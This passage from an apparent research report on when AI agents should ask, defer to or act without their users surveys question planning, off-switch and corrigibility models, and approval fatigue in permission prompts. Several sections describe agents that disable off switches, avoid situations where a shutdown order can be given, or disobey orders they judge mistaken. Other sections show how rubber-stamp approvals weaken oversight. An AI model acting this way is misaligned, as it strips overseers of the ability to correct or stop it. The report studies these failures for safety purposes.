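A planner can also treat a question as an action and look for the best point in the plan to ask it. *Within Task Preference Elicitation in Net Benefit Planning* (Lindsay, Craenen and Petrick, 2021) developed this approach for agents that meet each user only a few times, such as a robot tour guide. The planner starts with a list of unknown facts about the user, for example whether they like the outdoors. Asking about one of them has a cost and splits the plan into a branch for each answer. To score a plan, the planner follows the branch that matches each possible type of user and adds up the value of the goals reached, minus the cost of the actions and questions.

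Suppose a tour has time for one more stop. A pub is worth 40 to sociable users and 20 to everyone else, a museum is worth 30 to all users, and half of users are sociable. If the guide doesn't ask whether the user is sociable, either stop is worth 30 on average. If it asks, it can take sociable users to the pub and the rest to the museum, for an average of 35. The question is worth asking if it reduces the value of the tour by less than 5 and comes before the guide sets off for the next stop.

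Lindsay and colleagues found that searching all the branches was practical only for small problems, so they used a faster kind of planner that treats the user's answer as something it can choose. Without a correction, such a planner never asks, because it can plan a visit to the pub and then select "sociable" as the answer, which makes every stop look ideal. They fixed this by scoring each stop at the moment of the visit. If the planner hasn't asked by then, the pub scores only its average value of 30, or its lowest value of 20 in another version. The pub can score the full 40 only if the planner asks first.

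In four simulated domains, the planner reduced total costs by 6.6% to 9.9% compared with one that couldn't ask questions, counting the value of missed goals as a cost. In three of the domains, Lindsay and colleagues also tested a version that could ask only at suitable moments, such as about museums while at a museum, and it reduced costs by 6.7% to 8.0%. Very short tasks left no room for a useful question, and in very large tasks the planner sometimes failed to commit to any goals.

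### When an answer comes too late

The tour guide's plan shows why an answer loses value once the agent has acted without it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* describes this with an upper bound. If V(0) is the value of an answer at the start, its value at time t is at most

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

where C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing fact. If an answer was worth 4 at the start and half of the work since then depended on it, it is now worth at most 2. The bound assumes that the agent can't undo any of that work.

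The researchers measured the effect on 84 tasks with a detail removed. The detail was the goal, an input such as which data source to use, a constraint, or background context. They gave it to the agent after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the agent normally needed, and compared the results with runs where the agent had it from the start or never received it. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with DeepSeek V3.2 on one of the three benchmarks. Each agent had three attempts, and the table gives the share of cases with at least one success.

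| Missing detail and type of task | From the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tool-using tasks | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, short tool-using tasks | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, code repair | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, code repair | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

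In the short tasks, learning the goal early nearly doubled the success rate, but most of the benefit was gone by the 30% mark. The value of learning an input declined more gradually. In code repair, even very late answers were much better than none, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code it has already written. These figures contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that any answer after the midpoint is worse than never asking. Each row is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. On the third benchmark, which simulates office work, agents failed so often that timing made no clear difference to success.

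Late answers also led to more wasted work. In the office tasks, none of the actions taken before an answer at the 10% point were unnecessary, compared with 22% of those taken before an answer at the 90% point.

In another 300 office sessions, the models could decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. In the short tool-using tasks, an answer about the goal would have lost most of its value by then. These models are about a year old, so newer ones may behave differently.

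### Limiting the number of questions

Capping the number of questions per task is a simple way to protect the user's attention. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, call this cap an interruption budget. It covers questions the agent chooses to ask, but not required ones such as identity checks.

They also measure how demanding the questions are. A language model rates each question's readability r from 0 to 20 and its value v from 0 to 10. A question has high value if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent can't get it from the conversation or its tools. The user-attention cost of one question is

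1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

Suppose Friday asks whether to tell a client that the user will be late, and the question scores 18 for readability and 9 for value, giving it a cost of 1.2. If Friday instead asks when the meeting starts, which is in the calendar, the question might score 18 for readability and 1 for value, giving it a cost of 2.

Two annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations, with the same number of questions in both conversations of a pair. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation with the higher attention cost to be more tiring 75% of the time. The number of words in the questions predicted their choice only 57% of the time, so pointless questions seem to bother people more than long ones.

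Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users who revealed details only when asked. With no limit on questions, agents asked 2.8 per session and scored 49.4 out of 100 for task completion.

| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Points lost | Share of the benefit of asking that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
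| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The limited agents kept 86% to 94% of their total points, but this understates how much the limits hurt, because the agents could earn most of those points without asking anything. The last column is more informative and shows that a limit of one question removes about half the benefit of asking.

According to Zhang and colleagues, a limit on questions is better for users who would give up more than about two points to avoid one unit of attention cost. The best limit depends on the model. In telecom support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced attention cost by only 16%.

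A budget limits how many questions an agent asks but doesn't help it choose them. Zhang and colleagues added a review step in which the same model checks each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers and approves, rewrites or blocks it. With the same budgets, this reduced attention cost by another 13% but also lowered task scores by 0.8 points. The review removed 20% of the least valuable questions and only 5% of the most valuable. Without the record, it removed good and bad questions alike. Even with the record, it sometimes blocked useful questions in the shopping tasks because it mistook options on a product page for the shopper's known preferences.

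Per-task limits can also exclude questions that would be worth asking over many tasks. Wang, Zeng and colleagues limited how much effort their agent's questions could demand in each task. In 26 cases, asking about a single preference would have exceeded the limit, even though the benefit over 20 tasks would have justified the effort. They suggest letting unused allowance carry over to later tasks.

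A study with human participants suggests that agents can learn to ask fewer and better questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with simulated users. They hid details from image descriptions and rewarded the model for recovering as many as possible with a limited number of questions. Then 76 people each tried to recreate six pictures by describing them to an assistant, which asked questions until the person chose to stop or had answered fifteen.

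With the trained assistant, people answered 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9, finished about a minute and a half sooner, and got images closer to the originals. But its questions were about 21 words longer, and people read and wrote more in total, so an agent that counts only questions would overstate how much effort it saves people. Pranav M R and colleagues also tried training with simulated users who lost patience, but this gave no clear advantage, even with impatient users.

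### Users who want different kinds of questions

A single budget treats all users alike, although they may differ in how many questions they want and when. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, trained a model on such differences. They wrote 20 preferences for simulated users and used 12 in training. One user wants no questions, another answers only at the beginning, and a third wants the agent to ask only if it has tried by itself and got stuck.

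The training reward had three parts. The agent earned points for completing the task. It gained 0.05 if all its questions were easy to answer. It lost 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that required extra work, such as inspecting code. It also gained 0.05 for following the user's stated preference and lost points for violating it, including a full point if it asked any question of a user who wanted none.

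The main task was to find the parts of a program that needed fixing, starting from a vague bug report.

| Model | Task score | Sessions with low effort for the user | Sessions that followed the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Trained on task success only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Trained on all three parts | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

Training on task success alone made the agent worse at respecting preferences about questions. Adding the other two rewards corrected this with almost no loss in the task score.

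The preference score, though, leaves out sessions in which the agent asked nothing, so for a user who wants no questions it includes only failures. The trained agent asked at least one question in every session that began with a vague report. If that figure covers all 20 preferences, the agent also questioned users who had asked it not to.

The agent also did better on the eight preferences it hadn't seen in training, but these were all about format, such as asking questions in Italian, without commas or with a joke. The result therefore doesn't show that the agent can adapt to a new preference about when to ask. The users also stated their preferences, so the agent only had to learn to follow them. Friday would still have to infer a user's preferences from answers and interventions.

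Sun and colleagues then recruited 33 people with programming experience, who gave the trained agent an average rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the original model and 3.79 for GPT-5. The agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants thought it asked about the right number in 79%. They reported that it followed their preferences in 68%, well below the result in simulation, and some complained that it asked generic questions or too many.

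### Several agents and one person

When several agents work for the same person, each question can also delay the others. In the model by Wang, Liu and Wang, agents can search, work or ask, and each time period is long enough for one search, one unit of work or one answer.

Let p be the probability that the records contain the fact, and α the probability that one search finds it if they do. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

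q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ]

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 0.30 chance of success. If it fails, the probability that the records contain the fact drops from 0.60 to 0.43, so the second search has a 0.21 chance. If that also fails, the third has a 0.14 chance.

An agent that has asked and has no other work should keep searching while the person is unavailable, as long as

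q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

where η is the cost of the person's answer, w the cost of each period of delay, a the chance that the person is available in a given period, and c the cost of a search. A successful search saves both the answer and an average wait of 1/a periods. If η and w are 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1, the agent should stop after five failures. When it should first ask depends on how disruptive the notification is. At a notification cost of 1.5 or less, it should ask immediately and search while it waits. At a cost of 8, it should search until three attempts have failed.

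How soon an agent should ask also depends on its other work. Suppose the records have a 50% chance of containing the fact the agent needs, and one search is enough to find out. A search carries a penalty of 0.1, while a notification, an answer and a period of delay each carry a penalty of 1. The person is available half the time.

| Work that doesn't need the missing fact | Expected cost of searching first | Expected cost of asking first |
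|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no other work should search, since it would otherwise be idle. If it has one unit of work left, searching would delay that work, so asking first becomes slightly better. The chance that the person has to answer then rises from 50% to 75%. A better agent may therefore ask more often than a worse one.

The agents also need a way to decide whose question comes first. Swamy and colleagues' system scored each robot on its own state alone and sent the operator to the robot with the highest score. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no score of this kind is always optimal in their model. In their example, the person is always available and a search always finds the fact if it is there. Task A has a delay cost of 4 per period and a 75% chance that a search will settle it. Task B has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance. Task C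 has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the person can settle it.

| Waiting tasks | Expected cost if the person answers A first | Expected cost if the person answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first because it is more urgent. If C is also waiting, it is better to answer B first, even though A and B have not changed. A's agent can search in the meantime and will probably succeed, which would leave the person free to answer C next.

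Calculating the best plan for a large group of tasks is impractical, because the number of possible states grows exponentially. Wang, Liu and Wang's *pairwise policy* solves smaller problems instead. It first calculates the lowest expected cost Vᵢ of each task with the person to itself, then the cost Vᵢⱼ of each pair of tasks sharing the person. The difference is the price of sharing:

Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ

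Suppose two tasks lose 4 and 1 units of value for each period they wait, only the person can settle them, and the person is available half the time. The person should answer the more urgent one first. The other then waits two extra periods on average, so having both tasks share one person adds an expected loss of 2 units.

The policy estimates the future cost of a whole group by adding the single-task costs and the pairwise costs. In each period, it chooses which question to send, which one the person should answer, and whether each agent should search, work or wait. It makes these choices together to minimize the immediate cost plus the estimated future cost, then chooses again once the outcome is known. The estimate is exact when at most two tasks still lack a fact. When no search can succeed, the policy's cost is at most twice the lowest possible.

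On 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, its average cost was 0.07% above the optimum, and its worst result was 1.87% above. It cost 18% less than always asking the most urgent question first, 31% less than asking in random order, and 29% less than searching once before asking.

These three rules are crude, however. Wang, Liu and Wang also tested a policy that weighed searching against asking for each task as if no other task needed the person. The pairwise policy saved only 1.1% compared with this task-by-task policy, so for small groups most of the benefit comes from handling each task well. Coordination matters more as the number of agents grows. In a separate simulation, the saving over the task-by-task policy rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

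The researchers also ran the policies with agents based on GPT-6.1 Sol, which chose suppliers for a scripted manager. When the manager was rarely available and searching was costly, the pairwise policy saved 11% on average compared with treating each task separately. This is close to the 9% the model had predicted, but there were only ten groups of tasks and the result varied widely among them.

The policy needs estimates of how often searches succeed and how often the person is available. Moderate errors in these estimates raised its average gap from the optimum to at most 0.74%, but the gap reached 10% in the worst single case. The policy also assumes that every answer is correct and that the person's availability in one period is independent of their availability in the next. People often answer several questions in one sitting, so agents may do better to have their questions ready before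 the person returns.

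## Deferring when the preference model may be wrong

A planner that weighs or rations questions relies on the agent's estimate of what the user wants, and it asks less as the agent becomes more confident in that estimate. This is sensible if the confidence is justified, but an overconfident agent stops asking when an answer would help most.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) reduces the problem to one decision. An agent is considering an action whose value to a person is U. Only the person knows U, but the agent's sole aim is to do what is best for the person. The agent can act, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off. "Acting" covers anything that bypasses the person, including disabling the off switch. For Friday, the action might be cancelling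 a meeting, and switching off would mean leaving the meeting alone.

Suppose that the person always chooses correctly and that deferring costs nothing. The person allows the action only when U is positive, so deferring yields U or 0, whichever is larger. That is never less than U and never less than 0, and the same must hold on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the agent can do alone, so deferring is never worse in expectation. It is strictly better if the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative. This is nearly the same as the earlier result that a free question can't lower the expected outcome, except that here the agent must accept the person's decision.

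Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 6, because the judge blocks every bad action. If the judge errs with probability e in either direction, deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e, so it is better than acting only if e is below 0.4.

When a right action gains as much as a wrong one loses, the agent should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the agent is. When a wrong action loses more than a right one gains, a person who is less reliable than the agent can still be worth consulting. For example, if a right action gains 10, a wrong one loses 30 and the agent is 95% sure, it should defer as long as the person errs less than about 13.6% of the time.

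### When the agent becomes certain

Suppose Friday's user has agreed with its decisions 98 times in a row. The counting method now gives a probability of 0.99 that Friday's next decision will be right. But this meeting is unlike the others, and the true probability is still 0.6. The table uses the same stakes of +10 and −10.

| Friday's estimate that acting is right | Gain it expects from deferring to a perfect judge | Gain it expects from deferring to a user who errs 5% of the time | Actual gain from deferring to that user |
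|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 3.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | −0.49 | 3.5 |

The last column stays the same because Friday's confidence doesn't change what the user wants. At 99% confidence, Friday acts alone, although deferring would be 3.5 points better. Even with a perfect judge, an interruption cost above 0.1 would stop it from asking.

Real people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this. In their second model, the chance that the person allows an action rises smoothly with its value, and the agent's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of deferring is then

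Δ = σ² × S − |μ| × P(correction)

S measures how strongly the person's choice responds to the action's value, and a correction is any decision that overrules the agent's best guess. Suppose μ is 5, and the person would allow an action worth 5 points 73% of the time and one worth 10 points 88% of the time. Deferring is about 1 point better than acting if σ is 10, but about 1.2 points worse if σ is 2, even though the person and the agent's average estimate are the same.

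An agent is sometimes right to refuse to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But an agent with a badly mistaken model would treat a competent adult the same way.

Neth (2025) shows in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that even a small rate of human error can make deferring the worse choice. In his example, an assistant is considering booking a hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking is worth 40 on average, while deferring to a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, perhaps because she misspoke or is deceiving herself, the assistant does better by booking without asking. The limit is this low because the assistant expects a bad booking to lose only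 5 points on average, and a missed good one to lose 45.

At an error rate of 2%, this assistant would still be willing to hear Alice's answer, but it would book no matter what she said. Neth concludes that the game doesn't achieve its original purpose. Uncertainty was supposed to make an agent safe even if nobody could write down exactly what people want, but the designer has to get the agent's prior beliefs right, which may be just as hard. Neth also points out that some agents, such as those that give extra weight to the worst case, would avoid free information altogether.

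The game also assumes that the person's decision is the agent's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also concludes that deference depends on where else the agent can get the information, as well as on whether its confidence is justified.

### When an agent should disobey

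An agent that follows every order repeats any mistakes the person makes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare such an agent with one that treats each order as evidence about what the person wants and then chooses for itself. They assume the person gives an order for each of a series of separate decisions. If the agent's model of the person is correct, inferring preferences is at least as good on average as obeying, and better unless the person never errs. Eventually the agent follows only the orders that are best for the person.

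The result changes if the model is missing something the person cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions and preferences over ten features, agents whose models lacked some of those features disobeyed more than they should have and could do worse than an agent that always obeyed. Agents whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary at first but eventually gained the full benefit of acting on inferred preferences.

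A missing feature can lead to disobedience. For example, suppose Friday can delay a meeting by 5, 15 or 30 minutes, and its model assumes that each extra minute is worth the same amount to the user. The best delay is then 30 minutes if that amount is positive and 5 minutes if it is negative. Unless the user is indifferent, no preference in the model makes 15 minutes the best choice, so Friday can only treat the order as a mistake whenever the user asks for a 15-minute delay.

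Misjudging how often the person errs is less harmful for some agents. Milli and colleagues prove that an agent that picks the preferences under which the person's orders are most likely acts the same way whether it thinks the person is careful or careless. This holds only if the person's mistakes follow the assumed pattern, in which serious errors are rarer than minor ones. An agent that averages over possible preferences would do better with a perfect model, but it lacks this protection. Milli and colleagues recommend that, for now, agents err on the side of obedience.

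### An error that no order can correct

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which an agent infers preferences from orders, but a programming error makes the orders useless. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game. A risky plan is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. Only the person knows which value is correct. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus, so the agent calculates the −50 as +54.

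The faulty agent estimates that the plan is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it chooses the risky plan whatever the person orders, even if the order is to shut down. The fault and the bad case coincide 5% of the time, which loses 2.5 points on average. Since the plan can never earn more than 2, the person would be better off without the agent.

A wrong prior can have the same effect without a typing error. If the agent assigned zero probability to the bad case, the plan would be worth 2 in every situation it considered, and again no order could change its choice. The guarantee in the off-switch game doesn't cover either agent, because it assumes the agent's beliefs about the person are correct. Carey points out that people need an off switch mainly when that assumption fails.

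### When the person and the agent see different things

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the person knows everything relevant. But Friday may know from the GPS that the user will be late, while only the user knows how important the meeting is. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study this case in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They still assume a single decision and a rational person who shares the agent's goal and can answer without delay or effort.

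In the main example, an agent has code for deleting files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the agent knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system (seen by the person) | Old code (seen by the agent) | New code (seen by the agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
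| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person should allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. Running old code without asking and asking only about new code raises the average to 1.75. So even a perfectly rational person who shares the agent's goal would want it to act without asking sometimes.

If one side knows everything the other knows, it can make every decision. But Garber and colleagues show that an agent should sometimes defer less to a better-informed person. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the agent should always ask. If the person can see the whole number, the agent should act alone on one of the two kinds of code. The person can then infer from being asked that the code is of the other kind, and the full version number lets them use that information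 well.

Asking less often can make each question more informative. In one case in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), where asking and oversight both have costs, an agent that asks about every proposal does worse than one that asks only about doubtful ones, partly because the person can no longer infer from a question that something may be wrong.

A better solution is for the agent to say what it knows. If the agent in the main example told the person which code it had, the person could allow exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent that can report everything it observes can always defer without loss. For Friday, this means asking "You look about twenty minutes away, so should I delay the meeting?" instead of just "Should I delay the meeting?" Partial reports are less reliable. In one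 of their constructed examples, an agent that always defers almost never does so once it is allowed a single extra message. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

### Giving the agent more hypotheses

The most direct remedy for false certainty is to let the agent consider more ways it might be wrong. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, do this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that can fit a wide range of smooth curves to a person's choices. Such a model could learn that a user likes fifteen-minute delays best. Benavoli and colleagues confirm that when a person sometimes chooses badly, an agent has a reason to defer only if it is uncertain about that person's preferences.

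Adding hypotheses helps only if the agent's evidence hasn't already ruled them out. Suppose Friday includes the hypothesis that its user agrees with it only half the time. After 98 agreements in a row, the probability of that hypothesis is practically zero, so including it makes no difference. Suppose instead that Friday starts with a 20% probability that the user agrees half the time when the division director attends and 99% of the time otherwise. If the director attended none of the 98 meetings, the agreements aren't evidence for or against this hypothesis, and its probability is still 20%.

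When the director attends, Friday's confidence falls from 99% to about 89%. This makes deferring to a user who errs 5% of the time 0.6 points better than acting alone, rather than 0.4 points worse. Friday still acts alone for ordinary meetings, so it asks extra questions only where it has little experience.

This works only if Friday records who attends. Milli and colleagues' simulations support including such features even if many turn out not to matter. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that the loss from exaggerating its uncertainty grows with the number of actions available.

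A wider set of preferences also doesn't correct a wrong model of how preferences lead to behavior. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that, for a very wide class of these models, even tiny errors can in the worst case lead to badly wrong conclusions about what a person wants. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments in which better models of behavior reduced the error, and notes that the standard models are wrong in most applications.

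### Detecting orders the model cannot explain

An agent can also test its model before relying on it. Milli and colleagues have the agent obey its first ten orders and check, for each one, whether the preferences it would infer from that order alone would lead it to choose the same action. If the model is adequate, nearly every order should pass this check. If too many fail, the agent concludes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying. In simulation, this improved results for agents whose models were missing features and did no lasting harm to the others.

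The test can show that a model is wrong even if nobody knows what the model is missing. For example, Friday's linear model of delays would fail the test whenever the user ordered a fifteen-minute delay.

But the test can detect only problems that appear during the trial period. If the director attends 2% of meetings, there is an 82% chance that the director attends none of the first ten and a 13% chance that the director attends none of the first hundred. Friday should therefore keep testing after the trial period, particularly in new kinds of situations.

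Carey describes a failure that more testing would not catch. Suppose the user always delays meetings by sending a personal apology, while Friday delays them by sending an automatic notice. If Friday records both as "delay", it will predict the user's choices perfectly, pass the test and then start sending the notices that the user has been avoiding. The test compares the model with Friday's own records, so it can't detect a difference that Friday didn't record.

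### Deferring regardless of the estimate

Because every estimate can be wrong, a designer may want some deference that doesn't depend on estimates. A mild version uses d, the loss from bypassing a user who wants to decide. If d is 1, Friday expects to gain 0.6 points from deferring at 99% confidence, and still about 0.5 however certain it becomes. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the related argument that an agent that cares about respecting people's preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to disobeying their orders. However, if Friday learns d from its user, it may wrongly estimate d as zero, so the designer would have to set a minimum.

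*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) trains an agent to learn when to ask a person. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, while the person decides whether to trust or oversee it. Both learn from a shared reward that penalizes safety violations, questions and oversight. In a simple simulated world with lava, the agent learned to ask near the lava and act alone elsewhere, and it completed its task without a violation. The method also reduced violations in simulated tasks such as managing access to a smart lock. A language model played the person in those tasks, so they don't show how real users would respond. Someone must also define what counts as a violation, and an agent may not learn to ask about kinds of harm that never came up in training.

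A stricter approach is to build in obedience. In Carey's example, even an agent with the sign error gives the person an average of 0.9 points, instead of a loss, if it must obey a shutdown order. But if the faulty agent can avoid situations where the person can give that order, it does, and the loss returns. Friday could do something similar by asking only when its user is unlikely to reply, then taking the decision back. Carey recommends a small, separately checked shutdown module and some incentive for the agent to preserve it.

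*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) tries to supply that incentive by ranking the agent's objectives. Deference comes first, followed by keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no task reward can outweigh deference. Nayebi proves that for a single decision, the agent always waits for approval, however confident it is and whatever each side can see. This removes the incentives that Garber and colleagues found for bypassing the person. If the agent has learned these objectives imperfectly, the upper bound on its chance of failing grows in proportion to the error.

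The proof for longer tasks is much less useful. Its conditions can hold only if the agent gives each step less than a ninth of the weight of the step before, which would rule out almost any planning. Deference also doesn't guarantee good results. Nayebi shows that an agent can satisfy the main requirements for accepting correction and still do harm on average if the person approves harmful actions.

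The larger problem for an adjustable-autonomy system is that an agent that always defers has no autonomy to adjust. Suppose Friday is 99% confident, its user errs 5% of the time, a wrong decision by either loses 10 points, and asking loses 2 points. If Friday's confidence is justified, asking loses 2.4 points compared with acting. If Friday's true chance of being right is 60%, asking gains 1.5 points. Always asking is therefore worthwhile only if Friday is overconfident in this way more than 62% of the time. If Friday's errors lost 100 points and the user's still lost 10, the figure would fall to about 4%. Always deferring makes sense for a few decisions with severe consequences, but not for moving an ordinary meeting by fifteen minutes.

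Even for those decisions, the user may not reply, so the agent also needs a fallback that is safe even if its preference model is wrong.

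## Approvals given by habit and limits set by rule

Testing a preference model against the user's orders helps only if those orders reflect what the user wants. People who have to approve many requests in a row often stop reading them, and an agent that learns from their approvals may mistake a habit for a preference. So far, this report has treated every answer Friday received as a considered choice.

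Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which ask whether the agent may take a single action such as running a command. They reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The difference may be because people read plans more carefully, or because most commands are harmless and plans more often need changes.

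A research vendor hired by Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of these commands ran. The testers stopped 143 of them (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated check, a language model that reviews actions in place of the user, stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

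The testers had no files of their own to lose, so they were probably less careful than most users. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. The percentages don't count false alarms, so a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Still, these flaws can't easily explain such a large gap.

Uninformative prompts, as well as fatigue, can lead to careless approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 incident reports, attributes 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

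In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. An agent therefore can't assume that a user who corrects its code line by line also reads its approval prompts carefully.

### How little an approval reveals

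Bayes' rule shows how far an approval should change the agent's beliefs. Let W mean that the user would want the action if they thought about it. After an approval, the odds of W are

odds after = odds before × P(approve | W) / P(approve | not W)

Suppose a user approves 98% of the actions they want and 10% of those they don't. One approval multiplies the odds that the user wants the action by 9.8, which raises a probability of 50% to 91%. The testers approved dangerous actions about 83% of the time early in a session and 95% after 50 prompts. If the user approves unwanted actions at those rates, one approval multiplies the odds by only 1.18 and 1.03 respectively.

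| Share of unwanted actions the user approves | Probability of W after one approval | Approvals in a row to reach 95% | Probability of W after one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (careful user) | 91% | 2 | 2% |
| 83% (early in a session) | 54% | 18 | 11% |
| 95% (after 50 prompts) | 51% | 95 | 29% |

Refusals remain informative because a user who clicks through almost everything must have noticed something to refuse. The agent should therefore give a refusal much more weight than an approval. The counting method adds 1 for either, so 19 approvals in a row bring its estimate for Friday to 95%. If the user gave those approvals after 50 other prompts, they should raise a probability of 50% to only 64%.

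Even that is too generous, because the calculation treats each approval as separate evidence. If the user has stopped reading the requests, the system learns nothing from the next hundred approvals. The permission-prediction study described earlier avoided much of this problem by asking people about imaginary requests in a survey, but a system trained on approvals people give in the middle of their work would still have it.

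### Answers the agent never receives

Once an agent is confident enough to act alone, it stops collecting evidence about whether it should. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions with the automated check turned on than it did under the previous default. This is convenient for users, but it leaves far fewer answers from which to learn each user's preferences.

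Suppose Friday makes 100 decisions a month of a kind it treats as settled. With the usual stakes, a right action earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 30, and asking a question loses 2. The user's preferences then change, and Friday's choices are now right only 80% of the time. Each decision is worth an average of 2 points when Friday acts alone and 8 when it asks, so Friday loses 600 points a month by not asking. Its records still show the old rate of agreement because it has no new answers. The user may step in, but many people let small mistakes pass.

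The obvious remedy is to check a few settled cases at random. If Friday asks about five of the 100, there is a 67% chance that at least one answer reveals a disagreement. If nothing has changed and Friday is right 97% of the time, each check loses only 0.8 points compared with acting, or 4 points a month for all five. Friday has to choose the cases at random because questions about doubtful cases give it no information about the ones it considers settled.

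These checks also depend on the user paying attention. If the user objects to only 13.6% of the actions they don't want, the chance that five checks reveal the change falls from 67% to about 13%. Friday could ask "Delay or cancel?" instead of "Delay the meeting?", so that the user has to choose. It could also ask about a sample of finished actions at the end of the day, which would interrupt the user less but come too late to prevent a mistake.

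Adding more checks can make each one less reliable. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, after which the catch rate falls by 2 percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. With 125 deliberately difficult actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the reviewer checked every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64% of actions. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue instead of measuring it, and the assumption that reviewers start out perfect is very optimistic, given that Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early on.

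### When users change

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, the share of sessions without any manual approval rose from about 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions.

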